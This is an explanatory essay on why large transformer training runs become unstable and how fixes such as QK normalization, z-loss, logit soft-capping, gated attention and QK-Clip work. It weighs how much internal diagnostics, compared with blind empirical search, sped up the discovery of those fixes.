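# Would training-stability fixes have been found without looking inside the model? Internal diagnostics versus blind empirical search

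## How large training runs become unstable and what the four fixes do

Training is unstable when a neural network's error jumps or creeps upward instead of continuing to fall. In the worst cases, the run never recovers. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, are prone to instability, and the problem tends to get worse as models get larger. Developers now prevent many of these failures with small changes to the network or its training objective. Among the best known are QK normalization, z-loss, logit soft-capping and gated attention. Some researchers found such changes by measuring values inside a failing network, and others by trying variants and comparing the results. How much time the measurements saved matters outside engineering because it bears on how much research into the inner workings of AI models also makes them more capable.

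### A training run

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It computes those probabilities using its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input are called activations. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

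Training repeats one step many thousands of times. The computer runs a batch of text through the network, averages the loss, and calculates the gradient, which gives how fast and in which direction the loss would change if each weight changed. An optimizer, usually a version of the Adam algorithm, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the move. A rate that is too low wastes computing time, while one that is too high makes the steps overshoot. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, trained small transformers at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Without countermeasures, larger models broke down at lower learning rates, so a learning rate that works on a small model can fail on a large one.

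On a plot of loss against training steps, failure appears as either a loss spike or a slow divergence. A loss spike is a sudden jump that often recovers by itself. A slow divergence is a gradual rise that does not reverse. It wastes more compute than a spike because the fault may have been building up in the weights long before the loss began to rise.

### Attention and the softmax

Attention is the part of a transformer that brings information from other tokens to the one the network is working on. It consists of many heads running in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's activations by three weight matrices, which gives a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ together give an attention logit, a score for how strongly $i$ should draw on $j$:

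$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each query and key, 128 in many models. The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights that add up to one, and the head outputs the average of the values under those weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

If three tokens have scores of 12, 4 and 2, the softmax gives them weights of about 0.9996, 0.0003 and 0.00005. Adding the same number to all three scores doesn't change the weights, because they depend only on the gaps between scores. Scaling the scores changes those gaps, so dividing all three by ten makes the weights 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20.

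A second softmax sits at the end of the network. It turns the output logits, one score for each item in the vocabulary, into probabilities for the next token.

### Attention logits that keep growing

The dot product of a query and a key is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine measures how well the two match, and the lengths scale that match. Standard attention does not limit the lengths, and doubling both the query and key weight matrices quadruples every attention logit. Wortsman and colleagues found that attention logits grew because queries and keys got longer, not because they were better aligned, and they suspect that this quadratic effect is the cause. The logits also grew when they replaced the softmax with another function, so the softmax does not trigger the growth.

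Once the scores are large, though, the softmax output is nearly one-hot, with one weight close to 1 and the rest close to 0. The gradient reaches the queries and keys through the derivative of the softmax, the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(a) - aa^{\top}$, whose first entry is $a_1(1-a_1)$. That entry is about 0.25 for scores of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.2, but 0.0004 for scores of 12, 4 and 2. The gradient that could correct the queries and keys therefore shrinks several hundredfold, and it is zero when the output is exactly one-hot.

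Duvvuri, Patel and colleagues (2026) showed the effect on a toy problem in *LUCID*. They trained a one-layer transformer to copy ten digits, which requires sharp attention, and then switched the task to running averages, which requires spread-out attention. The off-diagonal entries of the derivative shrank about a thousandfold during the copying phase, and the loss stayed high after the switch.

A vanishing gradient explains why a head stops learning, but it does not by itself explain why the loss climbs. Rounding error may explain the rise. Most large runs do much of their arithmetic in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. In the exact gradient for a query, the part common to all keys cancels out. Rounding makes that cancellation incomplete, and the leftover error grows with the length of the key vectors. When attention is nearly one-hot, the true gradient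 is close to zero, so the error outweighs it.

*Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) traced a failure of this sort in a 450-million-parameter model. Training looked healthy for 25 billion tokens. Then the size of the gradient rose a thousandfold, and the loss finished 0.2 above that of an otherwise identical run with 32-bit attention. Recomputing the attention gradients of two layers in 32-bit arithmetic removed almost all of the excess. The bad gradients also pushed the logits up further, which in turn made the gradients worse. These results come from one widely used attention program, FlashAttention-3, and don't show that rounding causes every such failure.

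The scores in real failures are far larger than those in the example. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) describes an 8-billion-parameter image model whose attention logits passed 50,000. Its loss fell normally at first but was rising steadily within 2,000 steps.

### Output logits that drift

Write $y_i$ for the output logits and $Z$ for the sum of their exponentials, the softmax's normalizer. Then

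$$p_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{Z}, \qquad \log p_i = y_i - \log Z$$

If $\log Z$ is zero, each logit equals the logarithm of its probability. The ordinary loss does not keep $\log Z$ at zero, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 12, 4 and 2, for example, give the same probabilities, and so the same loss, as 112, 104 and 102. The logits can therefore drift together, and in long runs they do. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) reports measurements on a 1-billion-parameter model in which logit growth was mainly a shift shared by all the logits.

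The optimizer seems to cause the drift. The gradient of the loss sums to zero across the vocabulary, so plain gradient steps would leave the average of the output weights unchanged. Adam divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. This measure differs between common and rare tokens, so the steps no longer cancel and the average drifts.

In exact arithmetic the drift would leave the probabilities unchanged, but in low precision, rounding can change them. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) repeats a small example with eleven logits, one at 128.5 and ten at 128. The first item should get a probability of 0.142, but bfloat16 has no number between 128 and 129, so 128.5 is rounded to 128 and the probability drops to 0.091. If the same logits were near zero, bfloat16 would preserve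 the 0.5 gap.

In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) tested this account by changing only the precision of the output layer in 28-million-parameter models. Runs that kept that layer entirely in bfloat16 failed first, and runs with the usual mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers failed later. The 32-bit runs stayed stable, even though their output logits also grew. This is good evidence that rounding causes the failures, although the models were tiny and the learning rate was deliberately high. Chen and colleagues call these failures "time-bomb spikes", but they are slow divergences in which the loss rises late and does not recover. Wortsman and colleagues also saw output-logit failures towards the end of training, and in their example the logits became very negative.

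### What each fix does to the numbers

QK normalization rescales queries and keys before they meet:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{N(q_i) \cdot N(k_j)}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad N(z) = g \odot \frac{z}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_m z_m^2}}$$

Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and $g$ is a learned scale with one number per entry. Queries and keys have separate scales, each shared across all tokens. Some models instead use LayerNorm, a similar method that can also subtract the mean. Before scaling by $g$, every query and key has length $\sqrt{d}$. If every entry of $g$ is 1, the score is therefore $\sqrt{d}$ times the cosine of the angle between the query and the key, so for $d = 128$ it is at most $\sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$.

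The scores 12, 4 and 2 result if $d$ is 4, the query has length 6, each key has length 5, and the cosines between the query and the keys are 0.8, 0.27 and 0.13. Normalization cuts every length to 2, so the scores become 1.6, 0.53 and 0.27, and the attention weights become 0.62, 0.21 and 0.16. Making the query ten times longer does not change the normalized scores, but it would raise the raw ones to 120, 40 and 20. If sharper attention lowers the loss, training can raise the learned scales. A combined factor of 3 brings the first weight back up to 0.94.

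The learned scales in QK normalization can also let attention logits grow, because the scales are weights that can themselves grow during training. In the tabular-prediction model of *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* (2026), QK normalization helped, but the scales kept growing in one layer. In the *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), attention logits still grew when all the heads of a layer were normalized as one long vector, because this limits only the heads' total size and a few heads can take most of it. Normalizing each head separately suppressed the growth.

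QK normalization also discards information that standard attention stores in the lengths of keys. Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, shuffled these lengths among tokens in trained 190-million-parameter models. The loss rose by 0.188 with standard attention and by 0.00012 with QK normalization. Going without this information did little harm, since across five model sizes the validation loss with QK normalization was lower than the standard model's or within 0.01 of it.

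Logit soft-capping works on the scores themselves:

$$s \leftarrow c \, \tanh(s/c)$$

The function tanh is close to a straight line near zero and flattens out at 1 and −1, so the result always lies between $-c$ and $c$. *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024) sets the cap at 50 for attention logits and 30 for output logits. A cap of 50 turns scores of 12, 4 and 2 into 11.8, 4.0 and 2.0, and the first weight is still above 0.999. At its usual setting, soft-capping therefore stops runaway growth but still allows one-hot attention. A cap of 5 would reduce the scores to 4.9, 3.3 and 1.9, giving weights of 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04. Differences between scores nearly disappear when the scores are far beyond the cap. With a cap of 50, scores of 1,200, 400 and 200 all come out within 0.04 of 50, so the head weights the three tokens almost equally. The gradient through the flat part of the curve is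 also close to zero.

The z-loss leaves the network alone and adds a term to what training minimizes:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p_{\text{correct}} + \lambda \log^2 Z$$

The usual coefficient $\lambda$ is 0.0001. If the output logits are 12, 4 and 2, $\log Z$ is 12.0004 and the penalty is 0.0144, nearly forty times the ordinary loss of 0.0004 when the first item is correct. Subtracting 12 from all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged but reduces the penalty to almost zero. With logits of 112, 104 and 102, the penalty would be 1.25. The z-loss therefore controls the overall level of the logits, which the ordinary loss does not constrain. It sets no hard limit, and Stollenwerk and colleagues point out that it affects logits unevenly. $Z$ depends mostly on the largest logits, so a single logit can become extremely negative without increasing the penalty. In the 28-million-parameter runs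 of Chen and colleagues, the z-loss still limited the rounding error and prevented the late failures.

Gated attention acts after the softmax. If $Y$ is the output of an attention head and $X$ the input to the layer, the gated output is

$$Y' = Y \odot \mathrm{sigmoid}(XW)$$

where $W$ is one more learned matrix and the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Give the three tokens in the example the values 3, 1 and −1. With a weight of 0.9996 on the first, the head outputs 3.00. If $XW$ comes to −2, the gate is 0.12 and the output drops to 0.36. If it comes to 2, the gate is 0.88 and the output is 2.64. In both cases the attention weight is still 0.9996, because the gate bounds no logit and penalizes none. It changes how much of a head's result reaches the rest of the network. An ungated head must always return some average of the values, as its weights add up to one, while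 a gated head can return next to nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, saw far fewer loss spikes with the gate in place, though the formula alone does not make it obvious why.

### Sweeps and diagnostics

An ablation sweep compares the results of training runs that differ in one component or setting. In *Methods of Improving LLM Training Stability*, Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran one on ten versions of an 830-million-parameter language model, training each at six learning rates from 0.006 to 0.08 and recording whether it converged. The unmodified model converged only at the lowest rate. With either QK normalization or soft-capping of the attention logits alone, it converged at rates up to 0.04, and with both together, up to 0.06. No version converged at 0.08. A researcher could choose the best version from these results alone,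 without knowing what an attention logit is.

An internal diagnostic is any measurement of activations, attention patterns, gradients or weights that helps explain or predict how training goes. Rybakov and colleagues used one too. Before the sweep, they compared the size of each layer's output in a run that converged and a run that diverged. By step 1,000, the outputs of the layer that produces queries, keys and values were more than twice as large in the diverging run, and the outputs of two other kinds of layer had also grown markedly. This suggested normalizing those two as well as the queries and keys. In the sweep, doing so made training no more stable than normalizing queries and keys alone, so only one of the three places they had identified was the right one to normalize.

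Measurements of this kind can also show a problem before the loss does. In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged the attention gradients of an 8-billion-parameter model and tracked the pattern of its weight updates. In one run, the pattern diverged from a healthy run's about 4,000 steps before the loss began to rise, while the loss and the size of the gradient were both still falling.

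## Stating the comparison: looking inside versus searching on the loss alone

Researchers measured attention logits and gradients, and fixes for unstable training followed. To work out how much time this inspection saved, we have to compare what happened with an imagined history in which the same teams had the same computers and met the same failures, but could measure less. Nobody observed that history, so any figure for the time saved is an estimate, and it depends heavily on what the imagined teams could still measure.

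### What a team can look at

At a minimum, a team sees the loss, the benchmark scores and whether the run diverged. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, reports detecting loss spikes automatically by checking how abnormal the current loss is compared with its recent history. A team can learn from the loss that a run is failing and which variant fails less often, but not which part of the network is at fault.

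The next signals are the sizes of gradients, weights and updates. Most training programs already compute the overall size of the gradient so that they can clip it, which means scaling it down when it exceeds a limit. The developers of an earlier model in the same family logged the sizes of the gradient and the weights throughout pre-training (*K2-V2*, 2025). But one number for the whole network doesn't predict instability well. In the *K2-Horizon* runs, the size of the gradient gave little warning of a loss spike.

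Measuring each layer separately can work better, if the team picks the right layer. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) tracked the ratio of each layer's gradient size to Adam's running estimate of that size. In a large image model, 14 of 15 loss spikes came one to eight steps after this ratio jumped in the patch embedding, the layer that first turns pieces of the image into activations. By chance, a given loss spike would have followed a jump about 1% of the time. The researchers tuned their definition of a spike by eye, which may make the result look stronger than it is. When they repeated the analysis on a random layer in the middle of the network, none of the loss spikes followed a jump, so a team monitoring only that layer would have concluded that the measurement was useless.

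Summary statistics of activations, such as the largest attention logit in a layer, take more effort to collect. FlashAttention computes these logits in small blocks and never stores the full set. Huang and colleagues write that reading out the largest one means either modifying that program or computing the logits again, and they consider both unacceptable in a large run. The overhead may be smaller than that suggests. SandAI's *Support Muon QK-Clip* documents an attention program that returns the largest logits while reducing throughput by about 1% to 3.5%, and NVIDIA's *core.optimizer.qk_clip* includes an option to log the number without acting on it. Once a library's maintainers have modified the program, everyone else can switch the measurement on.

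A team can also study single heads and their attention maps, the full grids of attention weights. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) proposes a cheap statistic for each head, the largest squared key length divided by the average one:

$$\mu_K = \frac{L \, \max_j \lVert k_j \rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert k_j \rVert^2}$$

where $L$ is the number of tokens. It equals 1 when all the keys have the same length, and it rises when one key dwarfs the rest. Across 16 trained models, 99.8% of 5,888 heads scored 5 or less, so the paper suggests 5 as a warning threshold. That threshold comes from finished models, and its value as an alarm during training is still untested.

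The most detailed kind of inspection involves looking for learned features, which are patterns of activation that represent something in the input, such as a language or an open quotation mark, and for circuits, which are the chains of weights that compute those features. Many people use "interpretability" only for this kind of work. By contrast, an engineer can log the largest attention logit without a theory of what the attention head does.

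A more detailed measurement is not always more useful. Huang and colleagues give an example from mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Some teams track the similarity between the router's weights for different experts to check whether the experts are becoming redundant. But adding the same vector to the router's weights for every expert can raise the similarity without changing any routing decision. The similarity is about 0 in GPT-OSS 120B and 0.5 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, yet the two routers spread their probabilities over the experts to almost exactly the same degree.

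### What a diagnostic can do for a search

A diagnostic can suggest a candidate fix. A post on the machine-learning blog kexue.fm describes measuring the largest attention logit and finding that it kept rising during training, at a linear rate or faster. That finding led to QK-Clip, which shrinks a head's query and key weights whenever the head's largest logit passes a threshold. A team could not run QK-Clip without computing that logit.

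A diagnostic can also rank candidate fixes or rule one out. *MUON-RT* (2026) describes further training of a 7-billion-parameter language model, partly with Muon, an alternative to Adam that can make attention logits grow. At the start, the model's largest logit was already about 4,800, and more than two dozen heads had logits over 100, the threshold the developers of QK-Clip used. Training then changed the largest logit by no more than 1%, so the researchers concluded that QK-Clip was unnecessary in this setting. To reach the same conclusion from the loss, they would have had to compare runs with and without it. Diagnostic rankings can be wrong, however. The activation measurements of Rybakov and colleagues suggested three places to normalize, and normalizing helped at only one of them.

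Internal measurements can also show that a small training run reproduces a failure seen in large ones. A small model that diverges at a high learning rate may be failing for a different reason than a large model at a normal one, even if their loss curves look much the same. Wortsman and colleagues tracked the largest attention logit as well as the loss, which gave them a reason to think that the small models were failing in the same way as the large ones. If they were, a small run is enough to test each candidate fix.

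Finally, a diagnostic can explain a fix that somebody has already found. Unlike the other three jobs, this one cannot have brought the fix any sooner, and the explanation need not be correct. Batch normalization, a widely used method that rescales activations using averages over a batch, was said to reduce "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of activations during training. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) objects that the method's inventors never defined this idea precisely, that later work suggests the explanation may be wrong, and that other researchers repeated it as fact. If an explanation leads to a later fix, it counts as a suggestion for that fix.

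### Three scenarios and the gain between them

The estimate needs three scenarios:

- **Blind search.** Teams see losses, benchmark scores and divergences, and make no internal measurements at all.
- **Routine monitoring.** Teams log gradient sizes, activation sizes and similar numbers to keep their runs alive, but nobody does interpretability research.
- **Actual history.** Teams monitor their runs, and some researchers also study what happens inside the network.

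Routine monitoring is the realistic alternative. *OPT* (2022) describes how the team training a 175-billion-parameter language model noticed that the loss tended to diverge when the activations of the final layer spiked. The multiplier that keeps small gradients from rounding to zero in 16-bit arithmetic also fell to zero at those times. The team used both signals to choose restart points, in order to rescue the run rather than as part of a research programme. Blind search is more of a limiting case, since hardly any large team would ignore a gradient size that its software already computes. Estimating how well it would have done is still useful, because that puts an upper limit on what all kinds of inspection could have contributed.

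Let $T$ be the time from when a failure first holds up training to when teams can reliably avoid it. The counterfactual gain is the difference in $T$ between two scenarios:

$$G_{\text{all inspection}} = T_{\text{blind}} - T_{\text{actual}}, \qquad G_{\text{research}} = T_{\text{monitoring}} - T_{\text{actual}}$$

As an invented example, suppose a fix took 4 months with interpretability research, and would have taken 5 with only routine monitoring and 12 with blind search. Looking inside the model saved 8 months compared with blind search, but interpretability research saved only 1, because the right baseline for it is routine monitoring. The gain can also be negative if people pursue the wrong fix because of a misleading measurement.

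The same subtraction works for compute, but the result can differ a lot from the result for time. A laboratory that trains twenty variants at once uses the compute of twenty runs but waits only as long as one run takes, so blind search may use a lot of compute without being slow.

$T$ ends when teams have any way to avoid the failure, whether or not anyone has found a particular formula. In the sweep by Rybakov and colleagues, QK normalization and soft-capping each raised the highest workable learning rate to the same value, so teams with only one of the two might have lost very little.

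### What counts as evidence

The evidence for $T_{\text{blind}}$ and $T_{\text{monitoring}}$ is indirect, because we can't rerun history. One kind of evidence is that a component already existed for another purpose, so a blind searcher could have considered it. That doesn't show that anyone would have tried it on an unstable run, when so many other components were also available.

Independent discovery is better evidence. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made at about the same time. They concluded in 1922, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton proposed that all discoveries are in principle "multiples", meaning that more than one person makes them independently, and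 that the ones made only once need special explanation. Part of his explanation, in the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary, is that these are forestalled multiples, which somebody else would have discovered if the first person had not. Training fixes can be forestalled too, because a team that reads about a working fix copies it and can no longer discover it independently. A lack of independent rediscoveries is therefore weak evidence that a fix was hard to find.

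Merton was more careful about inevitability than his slogan suggests. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, points out that lists of multiple discoveries include the people who succeeded and usually leave out those who worked on the same problem and failed. Nobody knows how many scientists, or of what ability, a given problem requires. He also argued that a genius is equivalent to many lesser scientists, who together would have made the same discoveries. A diagnostic can be valued similarly, by the number of blind runs it replaces.

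Measured rates of independent discovery vary widely. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several studies and estimates a rate of about 2% to 3% for a typical scientific paper. If that were the yearly chance of someone else publishing an abandoned idea, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years would be 54% to 67%. For an important idea, the yearly chance might be 10%, which would lower the 20-year figure to 12%. Brian Potter's essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* covers only famous inventions, 190 of them from 1800 to 1970. He found several serious efforts or workable descriptions for 105, and several successes or near-successes for 72.

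Training instability probably belongs nearer the high end. Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, but the importance of fixing a failing run on a thousand processors is clear from the start. Old base rates need some caution, however. Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Spreading Out Across Expanding Idea Space*, report that patent interference, a measure of simultaneous invention, has fallen by 98% over nearly two centuries as inventors have spread out.

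Independent discovery of a fix is evidence about blind search only when at least one of the groups searched on the loss alone. If two groups both measure attention logits and both arrive at normalization, the fix did not depend on either group, but it may well have depended on measuring logits.

That makes a search without internal measurements the most direct evidence available, if someone actually ran one. Such a search is a small part of the imagined history, and we know the resources it used and what it found.

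### How the estimate can go wrong

A paper that presents a diagnosis, then a fix, then an experiment may describe work that happened in another order, with the diagnosis added at the end. Lipton and Steinhardt complain more generally that papers present speculation as explanation, and that authors often propose many changes without testing which one produced the gain. Readers who accept such accounts will overestimate how much diagnosis contributed. Papers can also omit diagnostic work that did take place. Wortsman and colleagues credit QK normalization partly to investigations by Gilmer and others that were unpublished at the time, so the papers alone don't show everything the inventors examined.

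Hindsight biases the estimate in favour of blind search. Each of the four fixes fits on one line, and a sweep over ten variants that includes the right one seems to need little compute. A team at the time would have had to choose those ten from everything it could plausibly change, including the data, the optimizer, the initialization and the number format. The same problem comes up in *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a 2024 discussion on the forum LessWrong in which John Wentworth asked for discoveries that nobody else was close to making. He suggested special relativity. Another participant replied that experiments had already ruled out most of the alternatives by 1905, then conceded that this might be hindsight bias. One respondent noted that even rivals' testimony is doubtful evidence, because they can't know what their own students would have found a year later.

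A sweep can also look blind even though earlier knowledge of failures shaped its list of candidates. Wortsman and colleagues could have chosen QK normalization and the z-loss for their small models from the loss curves alone, but both had already been used to fix known failures in large models. Such a sweep shows that the loss is enough to recognize a good fix. It doesn't show whether the loss would have been enough to come up with the fix, which is probably harder.

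An automated search can still use internal diagnostics. In *Reactive Optimizers* (2026), an AI agent supervising the training of an image generator traced 17 of the 18 gradient spikes it had logged to a single module. It then gave every weight tensor its own clipping threshold, so that a spike in that module would no longer shrink the updates everywhere else. This search counts as diagnostic because the agent found the faulty module by inspecting gradients, even though no human looked for it.

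## QK normalization: from translation models to the 8-billion-parameter failure

QK normalization began as a way to improve machine translation. In *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020) tested it on language pairs with little training data, from 10,000 example sentences for Galician to English up to 214,000 for Arabic to English. Their models had 31 to 48 million parameters, and the longest run took 38 hours. None of their experiments involved a failing run.

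### A small gain in translation

Translation researchers were already trying normalization in different parts of the transformer and comparing the results. The model that Henry and colleagues started from combined three such changes. Its developers credited each with raising BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one, by about 0.3 points.

The new idea came from the softmax formula. Scores of 760, 752 and 750 give the same attention weights as 12, 4 and 2, so the first token takes almost all the attention even though the second score is only about 1% lower. Henry and colleagues conjectured that such differences, tiny in relative terms, drown out the other tokens and limit the patterns a head can learn. They replaced the dot product with the cosine between query and key, multiplied by a single learned number $g$:

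$$s_{ij} = g \, \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\lVert q_i \rVert \, \lVert k_j \rVert}$$

In the English-to-Vietnamese test, removing the learned number $g$ lowered BLEU from 33.24 to 24.53. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so without $g$ no attention score can exceed another by more than 2. In a 72-word sentence, a head could then never give one word more than about 9% of its attention, even if that word had a cosine of 1 and every other word had a cosine of −1.

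Henry and colleagues set the starting value of $g$ to $\log_2(L^2 - L)$, where $L$ is a typical length for a long sentence in the training data. A length of 72 gives 12.3. They chose the definition of "long" through a small blind search, training with seven definitions and comparing test scores, which ranged from 32.58 to 33.24. They also tried normalizing the values along with the queries and keys, but dropped that version because it scored only 32.34.

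Across the five language pairs, the new model beat the old one by an average of 0.928 BLEU. Galician, which had the least data, gained 2.20, while the other four pairs gained between 0.45 and 0.68. The new model also used a different normalization elsewhere in the network, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

The paper's only evidence from inside a model is a set of heatmaps showing where four heads in one layer directed their attention. The ordinary heads concentrated on a few words, and the normalized ones spread their attention more widely. Henry and colleagues call the comparison "obviously not systematic". Half of the heatmaps come from a model that already used normalization, so the comparison could only support an idea they already had. They arrived at that idea by reasoning about a formula and selected it using BLEU scores.

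Henry and colleagues left larger datasets to future work and wondered whether the benefit would shrink with more training data. A reader in 2020 would have seen a modest improvement in small translation models and had little reason to connect it with divergence in large models.

### The failure at 8 billion parameters

Image researchers arrived at a similar formula after looking at attention maps. In late 2021, a team at Microsoft described Swin Transformer V2, a family of image models with up to 3 billion parameters. In their large models, a few pairs of pixels often dominated the attention maps of some heads. The team replaced the dot product with a cosine divided by a learned number, which is equivalent to multiplying the cosine by $g$. Inspecting the maps probably did suggest this fix, because the maps came from the models that needed it.

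QK normalization became a standard stability fix because of work in early 2023 by Djolonga and colleagues at Google, who were scaling up another kind of image transformer. The largest earlier model of this type that used all its weights on every input had about 4 billion parameters. At around 8 billion, the loss diverged after a few thousand steps. The team found extremely large attention logits, which had made the attention weights almost one-hot. Applying LayerNorm to the queries and keys stabilized an 8-billion-parameter model that had diverged without it. With the same change, they trained a 22-billion-parameter model for 177,000 steps.

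The fix came from a study by Justin Gilmer and others, which was unpublished at the time. Gilmer also co-wrote the 22-billion-parameter paper, so some of the people working on the failing run already knew the fix. An outside reader cannot check whether Gilmer's group measured the logits first and then thought of normalization, or tried normalization first and explained it afterwards. The published account supports only the narrower claim that when the 8-billion-parameter run failed, the measurement pointed to one place in the network, and a fix for that place was already available.

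A month later, Shuangfei Zhai and colleagues at Apple described the same symptom under the name "attention entropy collapse". The entropy of a head's attention weights,

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij},$$

is high when attention is spread out and zero when it is one-hot. For three tokens with scores of 12, 4 and 2 it is about 0.004, while equal attention would give 1.10. Zhai's group tracked this number during training and found that very low entropy went together with instability.

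*Controlling changes to attention logits* (Anson and Aitchison, 2025) summarizes their remedy as splitting each weight matrix into a learned number and a matrix whose largest singular value is 1. The largest singular value is the most a matrix can stretch a vector, so this limits the length of queries and keys without normalizing them directly. The two groups had found nearly the same symptom but chosen different fixes. Inspection narrowed the search to whatever makes attention scores large but did not determine which change to make. Since both groups had looked inside their models, their similar findings are not evidence that a blind search would have succeeded.

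### Where a failure starts and where it can be stopped

Large attention logits could have been a side effect of some other fault, in which case normalization would have suppressed the symptom without fixing the cause. In *One QK Channel, Many Sources*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in small language models by deliberately adding rounding errors and observing where the damage appeared.

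In one experiment, the errors affected only the gradients of the value weights or of the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention. The largest singular value of the query weights still grew out of control, and all four runs without QK normalization collapsed. None of the four runs with it did, although the errors continued. In another experiment, the errors arose inside the attention calculation, and Xie and colleagues replaced the faulty gradients with accurate ones in one part of the network at a time. Correcting only the queries and keys prevented collapse in all eight runs. When they corrected only the feed-forward layers, seven of eight runs collapsed and the eighth stalled at a high loss.

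They also intervened on the growth directly. At each step they removed the part of the update along the three directions in which the query and key weights were already strongest, then rescaled the rest to the original update's size. The largest singular value of the query weights stayed between 11 and 15, and no run collapsed. When they instead removed an equally large part of the update in other directions, that value rose to between 237 and 491. This is much stronger evidence of causation than a logit and a loss rising together, though it comes from small models with deliberately low-precision arithmetic.

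These results support the case for diagnosis, because they suggest that the Google team was right to act on the attention logits. They also support the case for blind search, because if QK normalization works whatever the original fault, a team can use it without finding that fault. A sweep that happened to include QK normalization would have shown that it worked in every one of these cases.

Xie and colleagues then built a controller that monitors the attention logits and switches on QK normalization only when they pass a threshold. It rescued the runs, and on the plainest model the final losses were within 0.03 of those with normalization on from the start. Monitoring the logits therefore brought no clear advantage in loss over using normalization all the time. Cutting the learning rate at the same threshold failed to save the run, so detecting the problem was not enough without the right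 fix.

### QK-Clip, which needs the measurement

QK normalization became harder to apply when developers changed the attention design. When generating text, a language model normally keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory. Multi-head latent attention (MLA) saves memory by keeping one short vector per token, from which the full keys could be computed. In practice, the model folds the key matrix into the query and gets the same score directly from the short vector, without ever computing the full keys. Normalizing a key seems to require its length, which this shortcut doesn't compute.

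*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that this became a problem during the development of a trillion-parameter model trained with the Muon optimizer. In a trial run with 53 billion parameters, the largest attention logit quickly passed 1,000. The developers thought soft-capping was inadequate because the logits could keep growing before the cap was applied, and they believed that MLA ruled out QK normalization.

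kexue.fm's *QK-Clip*, written by the method's inventor, lists what failed first. The team lowered the learning rate of the queries and keys, and separately increased their weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at every step. Neither worked. In MLA, queries and keys consist of four pieces, three of which are available during generation, so the team tried normalizing just those three. The logits stayed small, but the model handled long texts badly. After these failures, the inventor decided to use the largest logit itself as the trigger.

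If $S$ is a head's largest logit and $\tau$ is the threshold, QK-Clip computes

$$\gamma = \min(1, \; \tau / S)$$

after each training step and multiplies the head's query and key weights by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ each. With a threshold of 100 and a largest logit of 400, $\gamma$ is 0.25. Both sets of weights are halved, and the logit falls back to 100. In MLA the piece of the key that all heads share stays unchanged, and the matching piece of the query takes the whole factor.

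The first version used the largest logit in a layer to scale down all of that layer's heads together. The team then looked at each head separately and found that only a few had exploding logits. In the example above, clipping the head at 400 would also have cut a healthy head's largest logit from 20 to 5, and repeated clipping could have pushed it towards zero. So the team switched to clipping each head on its own.

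This correction is among the steps in the history of QK normalization that are hardest to imagine without internal measurements. A team that saw only the loss would have had a working method and no sign that it was shrinking most heads unnecessarily. Small test models might not have revealed the problem, since kexue.fm also reports that clipping logits to as little as 30 made no substantial difference to their performance.

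The trillion-parameter run covered 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Some attention heads began to exceed the threshold of 100 at around step 7,000. By about step 70,000 all of them had fallen below it, and QK-Clip did nothing for the remaining 150,000 steps. There was no matching run without QK-Clip, so the smooth loss curve does not show how badly training would otherwise have gone.

### Alternatives that did not need the largest logit

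A team might have solved the same problem without QK-Clip. Anson and Aitchison trained models of about 1 billion parameters and found that they could stabilize a run with a very high overall learning rate just by lowering the learning rate of the query and key weights, which is an ordinary setting to include in a sweep. Their preferred method, QuacK, lowers the learning rate of each set of weights as the other set grows during training, because a change in the keys alters the logits in proportion to the size of the queries, and vice versa.

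With MLA, QuacK reached a lower loss than QK-Clip. Fixed, lower learning rates were also stable but gave a worse loss than QuacK, so measuring the size of the weights improved on a setting that a blind search could have found.

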